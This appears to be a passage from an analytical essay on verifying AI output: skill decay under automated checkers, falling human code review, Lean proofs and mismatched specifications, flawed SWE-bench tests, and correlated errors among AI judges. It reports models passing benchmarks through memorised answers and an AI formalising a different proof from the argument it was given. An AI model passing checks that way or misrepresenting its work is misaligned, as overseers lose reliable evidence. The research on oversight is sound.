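In the simulation, people without specialist training have a baseline detection ability of 0.25. Working alone with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, they catch about 13 percent of errors, and one unit of skill raises that to 30 percent. With a checker that adds 2.25 to the baseline, the same unit of skill raises detection from 47 to 59 percent. With a checker that adds 16, people already catch more than 99 percent of errors, so the unit of skill adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. Skill therefore benefits the organization less while a good checker is working.

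In each period of the simulation, the organization chooses how much routine work people should still do by hand and how much training to buy. It aims to minimize its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors. It loses 15 percent of its skill each period, and a working checker has a 3 percent chance of failing in the next period. The table shows the results when the checker fails after working for a long time.

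| Checker's own d′² | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill (d′²) | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works, but lowers detection from 75.0 to 21.5 percent when it first fails. The organization starts retraining immediately, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

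No one in the simulation is careless. Over the long run, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest, and has lower costs. But during outages it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the one with the weakest checker. The simulation assumes that errors don't cluster in outages. If they do, for instance because the same software update breaks the checker and introduces new bugs, the higher miss rate during outages matters more.

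An organization that wants protection during outages has to pay for it separately. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors in any outage would add about 15 percent to costs for the organization with the best checker and nothing for the other two. The organization with the best checker could instead accept more false alarms during an outage. Raising its false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent would increase its initial detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without any more skill, but people would have to handle four times as many false alarms.

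#### Why retraining comes too late

A promise to retrain people when the checker fails does not protect the work they do before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which the organization needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the outage begins. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To have at least 1 throughout, it must start with

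1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

So the organization needs 37 percent more skill than the job requires. With the 15 percent loss used in the simulation, it would need 63 percent more. It needs less if some trainees are already close to finishing, or if checking by hand during the outage rebuilds skill.

#### Where the result fails

Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration, so the 21.5 percent is not a forecast for any real workplace. The result also depends on people and the checker supplying independent evidence, and on the organization noticing when the checker stops catching errors, since otherwise nobody would start retraining.

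Human skill and the checker may also make each other more valuable. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret. In the model, this can happen only when the organization tolerates a false-alarm rate below about 2.3 percent. Under such a strict limit, weak evidence hardly ever justifies flagging anything, so each bit of added evidence, from skill or the checker, helps more than the one before. Even then, a better checker makes skill less valuable if the checker and the baseline evidence already catch at least half of the errors.

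Finally, training might easily replace the lost practice, so a better checker would not necessarily leave people less skilled. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives another reason why the effect could go either way. In its model, a more reliable AI makes a human fallback less necessary but also changes how much workers learn. People learn best from a system that mostly works and sometimes fails, so firms may keep them most involved when reliability is intermediate.

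#### How much practice a reliable tool leaves

*The Institutional Window* (2026) works out what share of cases people must handle actively to keep their skill constant. People gain skill φ from each AI failure they diagnose and lose γ on each case they leave to the AI, so the required share is

γ / (φp + γ).

If diagnosing a failure builds ten times as much skill as a person loses by leaving a case to the AI, people must handle half of all cases to maintain their skill when the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and 91 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. In the paper's radiology example, radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI. A hospital that did this would lose most of the benefit of the AI.

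That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paper shows that the required share still rises with reliability if people also learn from checking correct answers, as long as they learn less than they do from diagnosing failures. But if they learn half as much, the required share in the same example rises only from about 15 percent to 17 percent. How much reviewers learn from correct answers therefore matters more here than how reliable the AI is, and no one has measured it well.

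### When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

The break-even rule treats each check separately, but reviewers have limited time. If 300 outputs arrive each week and reviewers can check only 100, each check should be weighed against the best check it displaces. Reviewers should start with the outputs where p × d × L is highest, and some outputs that would be worth checking on their own will go unchecked.

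*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that ran into this limit. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

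The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and AI wrote about 90 percent of them by the end. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
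| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

People did not review less in total. If the starting shares applied to the early-2025 volume, about two-thirds more pull requests received a written human comment at the end than at the start, but about nine times as many received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled.

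It is less clear that quality suffered. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other companies may see smaller increases in output.

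Review declined for human-written code as well as AI-written code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20 percent longer to go from that review to a merge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a study of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few people who submitted many pull requests. Comments per line of code fell for both AI-written and human-written pull requests.

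Open-source projects may review even less. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### Is verification becoming the scarce resource?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical working paper, argue that the whole economy is heading towards the same bottleneck. In their model, more computing power and knowledge keep making it cheaper to automate a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on people:

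cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known / expert's experience.

A programmer learns within seconds whether code compiles, but a venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was sound. Experience helps an expert judge the result sooner, but it also raises her wage, possibly by more than the saved time is worth. A firm can safely automate a task if AI does it more cheaply than a person and if verifying it costs less than the firm's budget for safety. Catalini and colleagues expect a growing number of tasks to be cheaper to do with AI but too expensive to verify within that budget. They think firms will automate many of these tasks anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the harm.

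The model also includes the loop at the centre of the verification paradox, which Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". A firm that automates junior work later has fewer people who can verify AI output.

The software company's review figures fit this account, but several objections limit what we can conclude from it. One is that unverified work isn't necessarily worse. If output triples and the error rate falls by two-thirds, the number of errors stays the same even if nobody checks the extra output. OpenAI's own figures show hallucinations falling by about that much between its last two flagship models. Catalini and colleagues may be right that a smaller share of work will be verified, but the harm depends on what is in the unverified part.

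Firms can also spend too much on verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that choose how much AI to install and how much to spend on controlling it. If one firm's failures don't raise the risk for others, and the amount of AI is fixed, firms spend slightly more on verification than is best for society. The case for more verification is stronger when firms share a common risk. But even without one, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare in the model.

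The objection I find most persuasive is that the cost of verification isn't fixed. Catalini and colleagues describe it as limited by human biology, yet they also recommend tools that make AI systems easier to inspect and simulations that build experience faster, both of which would lower that cost. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that if verification is expensive only because nobody has invested in tools for it, it should become less expensive as the tools improve. Intel's proofs, for example, spare users from checking each division. How far this extends to other work depends on how much of that work has a specification exact enough for a machine to check against.

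## Which AI outputs can be checked by exact mechanical methods?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. Suppose somebody asks a language model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person who tried dividing by the primes in order would need 23 attempts to find one that worked. If the model answers 83 and 97, one multiplication on a calculator confirms the answer, whether the model reasoned its way there or guessed.

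Checking is harder if the model answers that no such numbers exist, because the checker has nothing to multiply and has to repeat the search or ask for a proof. Literature reviews have the same problem. A program can confirm that every paper in the review exists, but to find out whether the review omits an important one, somebody has to search the literature again and judge which papers matter. A strategy memo that recommends entering the Brazilian market is even harder to check. No calculation can settle whether the recommendation is right, and even after five years of results nobody will know how the alternative would have turned out.

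### What each method guarantees

A software test runs a program on an input whose correct result somebody already knows, and passing it guarantees nothing about other inputs. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year would pass a test on every year from 1901 to 2099 but get 2100 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Only a tester who knew that rule would think to try 2100.

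A type checker reads code without running it and confirms that each operation gets the kind of data it needs, so the program never multiplies a name by a date. In a strict programming language, this guarantee holds for every possible input. But a program that adds a discount to the price instead of subtracting it will still pass, because the price and the discount are both numbers.

Type checking is one form of static analysis, which means examining code without running it. Many other static analysis tools search for known kinds of mistakes, such as a password in the source code. These tools flag some correct code and miss some faults, so a clean report is evidence that the code is sound but not a guarantee.

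A proof assistant gives the strongest guarantee. In Lean, the best-known proof assistant, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem holds in every case it covers, provided the proof doesn't use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing piece of proof, or rely on assumptions the author added.

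A program can check whether a figure follows from the data by recomputing it. For example, it can check from a company's accounts whether sales rose 12 percent, but not whether the accounts are complete or whether sales are the right thing to measure.

Matching a citation against a database shows that the source exists, and a text search can show that a quotation is accurate, but neither shows that the source supports the claim. A programmer can look up a software package that a model suggests to check that it exists. But an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent, so a package that exists may still be dangerous.

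### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the owner of a business asks an AI to prove that her company can never make a loss, and the AI returns this Lean code:

```
theorem never_a_loss (income costs : Nat) :
    income - costs ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem is everything before the sign `:=`. It means that for any income and costs, income minus costs is at least 0. The proof after the sign uses the fact from Lean's library that no natural number is less than 0. Lean accepts the proof.

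The theorem is false as a statement about business, since a company with an income of 3 and costs of 5 has lost 2. The error comes from `Nat`, which makes income and costs natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at 0, which makes 3 − 5 equal 0. If the owner replaced `Nat` with `Int`, which includes negative whole numbers, the statement would be false and no proof of it would pass.

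The error is in the specification, not the proof, so checking the proof more carefully wouldn't help. Finding the error requires reading one line and knowing how Lean subtracts. People who use proof assistants therefore still have to read and write specifications. This is usually much less work than checking a proof, but it takes expertise, because the reader has to know both what the formal statement means and what the person who asked for it wanted.

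Writing a complete specification is hard, even for a simple task. A specification for a program that sorts a list must require that the output be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. Somebody who has never written or repaired such a program may not think of this. Intel's engineers had far more experience, but one of the bugs their proofs missed still came from an incomplete specification.

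### How far software tests can be trusted

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to measure how well models fix real software. Each of its 500 problems pairs a bug report from an open-source project with tests from the human-written fix. The model has to repair the code without seeing the tests. To choose the problems, software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates, with three engineers on each, and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

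Many flawed problems remained in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding problems that uses tests to check AI-written code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4 percent). Even if the other 362 problems have no flaws, that is about 16 percent of the benchmark.

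In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected fixes that worked. One problem was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests were too broad. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three, so a model failed if it fixed only the described fault. The remaining seven had other flaws.

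All of these are false alarms. Someone relying on AI-written code has more reason to fear wrong code that passes. The audit is a poor guide to how often that happens, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had tended to fail. But OpenAI did find that models could pass for the wrong reason. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or details of the description for some problems, which means the models had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

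OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same search for leaked answers found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI admitted that this benchmark isn't perfect either. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

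Tests in everyday programming rarely get this much scrutiny. If a language model writes both a program and its tests, the same misreading of the request can get into both, and the tests will pass. Tests also seldom cover some qualities that maintainers care about, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code, so maintainers may be right to reject a change that passes every test.

### Mathematics, the strongest case

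Mathematics suits exact checking because a theorem can be short even when its proof is very long. Fermat's Last Theorem states in one line that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof, which a swarm of AI agents had written in 11 days. It ran to about 13 million lines, and experts concluded that it worked. Lean checks the proof mechanically, so people don't have to read all those lines to know that the theorem is true. By November, Anthropic's researchers said they could do the same job in 30 hours.

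OpenAI has also moved toward Lean proofs for its new results. In February it attempted ten research problems with ordinary written proofs, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a 249-page document, and every result had a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the problems had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade.

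In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalize and verify it.

#### The October manuscripts

The largest release was OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on October 6, 2026. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the main results, while Quanta Magazine reports them for about a third of the results. They may be counting differently, or OpenAI may have added proofs after the release. On either figure, more than half had no Lean proof. Free Press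 Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results could contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on October 7 because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the three belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs. Lean catches this kind of error because the next step no longer follows. Mint adds that the company revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts are about 2 percent of the 722, but the true error rate could be much higher, since outsiders need time to read hundreds of papers.

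Outside checking has been slow, partly because many of the papers are hard to read. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about results without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A Lean proof would assure him that the theorem is true without helping him understand why.

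OpenAI has also withheld a proof altogether. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a claim from late October that the company's model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Until they release it, nobody else can check it by any method.

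#### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the written proof beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that the code had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

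Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, which is a weaker result. The Lean proof therefore gives no assurance about the paper's version to mathematicians who want to reuse the lemma. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem but by a different route from the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

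Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do that for every program, so their argument rules out a translator that handles every text perfectly. Good translations of most texts are still possible, just as programmers can prove that many particular programs stop.

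Formalizing a whole textbook is a harder test than formalizing a single theorem, because every definition and statement becomes a specification that the AI could get wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, was full of errors. By November, however, independent experts were satisfied with a formalization of a huge algebraic geometry textbook by a startup called Axiom Math. Axiom also formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and said it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Expert review had missed those errors, so in mathematics machines are already better than people at checking individual steps.

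### How much knowledge work these methods reach

Few fields have anything like a one-line theorem that states everything a reader needs to know. In most work, exact checks cover only some parts.

| Work | What an exact check can confirm | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The theorem is true as stated | Whether the statement means what its author intended, and whether it matters |
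| Computer program | It gives the right results on the tested inputs | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Financial report | The totals and ratios follow from the accounts | Whether the assumptions are sound |
| Legal brief | The cases exist and the quotations are accurate | Whether the cases support the argument |
| Literature review | The papers exist and the figures match them | What the review leaves out, and how far to trust each paper |
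| Strategy memo | The sums are right | Nearly everything else |

In the cardiology audit described earlier, about half of the confirmed errors were wrong numerical thresholds or fabricated attributions, which a program might catch by comparing every number and citation with the guidelines. This rough estimate covers only one kind of work, and it is optimistic because the program would have to find the right passage for each number. The audit also couldn't count omissions, since it examined only statements that a verifier had flagged.

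Catching half of the errors is well worth doing, but it can leave too few for an expert's check to be worthwhile. The expert in the break-even example should check only when more than 5 percent of outputs are wrong. If 8 percent are wrong and a program removes half of those, 4 percent are still wrong, and checking is no longer worth her time. Yet the remaining errors are mostly ones the program couldn't detect, such as an omission or a case that doesn't support the argument, and she may be the only one who could have caught them.

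## Can AI models check other AI output?

A language model can look for errors that exact checks miss. It doesn't need an exact specification, so it can search for a missing caveat or a case that doesn't support an argument. It can also review a program in about a minute. But its verdict is itself model output and may contain the same mistake as the text it checks.

### How one model checks another

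Suppose a language model has summarized a lease and written that the tenant must give 30 days' notice, when the lease requires 60.

A model judge receives the summary, along with the lease or a known correct answer if there is one, and returns a verdict or a score. A critic model comments on particular passages, which gives the reader something to look up that a score alone does not. For example, it might quote the sentence about 30 days and point to the clause that requires 60.

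In self-consistency checking, the user asks for a summary of the lease several times and distrusts any details that change, much as Kalai and colleagues did with factual questions. This works if the model misread the clause once, but not if it writes "30 days" every time because most leases in its training text contained that figure.

A search-based fact-checker splits the summary into claims, finds a source for each one and asks a model whether the source supports it. It will miss the error if it fetches the wrong clause or doesn't identify the sentence about notice as a claim.

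In a debate, one model argues for 30 days and another for 60, and a person decides which is right. The model arguing for 60 days can quote the clause, so the person doesn't have to find it. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

### How many errors they catch

AI judges do well when they are given the right answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against the official answers. It caught 97 percent of the answers that human raters considered wrong, but it also flagged 15 percent of those they considered correct, for example because they lacked detail. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 66.3 percent of the legal research it graded, close to the experts' 67.7 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did, but it failed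 good work about three times as often as it passed bad work.

AI judges can also be unreliable. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grades on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from the examiners' grades. A judge's accuracy also depends on how its instructions are worded. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy as a judge fell from 99.6 percent with the basic prompt to 83.5 percent with a long one, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 100 to 98 percent.

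In most work there is no official answer to check against, so the checker has to find the error by itself. To test this, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used models to insert 713 errors into research papers, each undermining a paper's main claims. They then asked five leading models of the time to list the most suspicious passages. GPT-5 did best, but its top ten passages included the error only 39.1 percent of the time.

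*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) reported worse results from an audit of Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models reviewed conference manuscripts containing 145 errors that Alharbi had verified a reader could detect. They caught 12.1 percent when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check the manuscript's claims. Pixtral-Large caught about 70 percent of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a sentence reporting that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures that the models had not received. Neither was a frontier model, so the audit is a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

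In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues tested stronger models on 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They planted 357 errors, from a small slip in a number to a reversed conclusion, and had each system review clean copies too. Their own system, Skepthical, combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations, and it retrieves the papers that a manuscript cites. The table shows the results for reviewers given detailed instructions. "False flags" are the share of a reviewer's objections to the clean copies that were clearly wrong. Unlike the false-alarm rate, this share ignores the correct statements that the reviewer left alone.

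| Reviewer | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

Detailed instructions made a large difference for some models. When the researchers simply asked for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 percent of the astrophysics errors, while GPT-5.5 still caught 60.5 percent. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, caught 28.8 percent with this short request and 61.0 percent with the detailed instructions. With the short request, it wrote no programs to check anything.

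Citation errors were the hardest to catch in astrophysics. Skepthical caught 46.7 percent of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7 percent. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, retrieving papers gave no such advantage, and GPT-5.5 caught 57.8 percent of the citation errors without looking anything up. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned that literature better in training. Skepthical missed citation errors mostly because it had not selected the claims for checking.

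In the most recent study, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 code changes that AI agents had made to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 30 of the 55 wrong changes (55 percent) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6 percent), which gives a d′ of about 1.7. The cheapest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 49 percent of the wrong changes and rejected 11 percent of the correct ones. Every model at every setting accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong changes.

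These were hard cases, because ordinary tests had already missed the errors. Some of the "wrong" changes may also have been acceptable. For 32 of the 55, a later check by Claude Opus 5.5 suggested that the original bug report did not require what the stricter test checked for. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI code review tool, though the results do not favor such tools.

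Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the changes a second time and gave the same verdict on all of them. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16 percent, but taking a vote among three reviews by the same model would probably help little.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

Suppose a model makes an error in 10 percent of items and a checker misses 20 percent of errors. If the checker's misses are independent of the model's errors, 2 percent of items get through with an error. Now suppose the checker shares half of the model's errors and misses all of those, which make up 5 percent of items. If it still misses 20 percent of the other errors, another 1 percent of items get through, for a total of 6 percent.

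A test with planted errors might not reveal the problem. If the checker did not share those errors, it would catch 80 percent of them, and the firm would expect errors to get through in 2 percent of items. The tests on research papers have this limitation. The code changes in the study by Shen and colleagues contained mistakes that agents had made, which makes its results more relevant despite the doubts about some of the labels.

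Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Across 349 models on questions with more options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the overlap could grow as models improve.

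A checker from another company doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, sharing a developer was associated with only 2 to 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Its most informative combinations of judges mixed leading models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

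Adding more models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. The questions may explain part of the overlap in wrong answers, because a good multiple-choice question has a wrong answer that would tempt people too.

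*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated how much information a panel of nine model judges provides. If each pair of judges has errors with a correlation of r, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

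People's errors may overlap less than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. This is a reason to keep a human checker even if she catches fewer errors than a model. But she loses some independence if she reads the model's verdict before forming her own, as the residents did when software marked normal arteries as aneurysms.

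Checkers that work in different ways can also be more independent. Skepthical caught 80 percent of numerical errors in astrophysics, and Claude Code caught 91 percent. Although both use Claude Opus 4.7, the errors they caught overlapped barely more than chance would predict, so together they would have missed only about 2 percent. A firm that wants a second opinion may therefore gain more from a checker that runs calculations or retrieves sources than from another model that only reads the same text.

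### Do people check better with a model's help?

OpenAI ran an early test in which people checked code with a critic model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to review code from ChatGPT. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in the code and rate critiques of it, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rate highly. It caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes lacked knowledge they needed, such as how a particular Python library works.

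Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, theirs were no more thorough but contained fewer of both, so the contractors were useful mainly as a filter. They often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, which could mean that they had little to add or that they had stopped looking. The test used short pieces of code, and a critic model from 2024 is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

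False alarms from a checking tool can lead to extra work, such as the additional follow-up scans that residents recommended in the aneurysm experiment. There are also signs that people check less when a model is checking too. At the software company that doubled its output, humans reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as AI reviews spread. The reviewers may have relied on the AI reviews or just run out of time.

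Debate has had some success with people who aren't experts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. For another group, a single model argued for one of the statements, sometimes the false one, and accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after).

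Those results are encouraging but modest, since guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers also had about half the participants start with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for correction. With roughly a hundred people in each group, the 9-point difference afterwards could be due to chance.

Debate was less reliable when models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a single confidently wrong adviser sharply lowered model judges' accuracy, while debate kept their accuracy steadier. Debate may help mainly because the judge always reads the case against a wrong answer.

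### Who checks the checker?

Model checkers weaken the verification paradox because they are cheap. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort cost about 12 cents. If an uncaught error costs $500, as in the earlier example, a check that catches 55 percent of errors pays for itself when only one output in 2,300 is wrong, before counting false alarms. Handling the false alarms costs more than the check. If a person spends $20 on each flagged output and always settles it correctly, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.5 percent. Having an expert check everything becomes worthwhile at 5 percent.

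People still have to judge the errors that AI reviewers flag, which can be hard. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists rated AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They were impressed that the models had read the papers' computer code and found problems there, which one scientist thought a human reviewer would not have done. Another wrote of a different claim, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code." A third, who had not gone through all of the code, thought the AI reviewer seemed to be right. People may be unable to tell whether an AI reviewer is right about material they don't usually check.

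Nobody flags the errors that an AI checker misses. If 17 percent of incoming code changes are wrong, then based on figures from Shen and colleagues, about 9 percent of the changes that Claude Opus 5.5 accepts at high effort are also wrong. Gan and Gan assume in their model that an organization notices when its checker stops catching errors. But an AI checker that shares the writer's mistakes approves the work, so the organization gets no warning.

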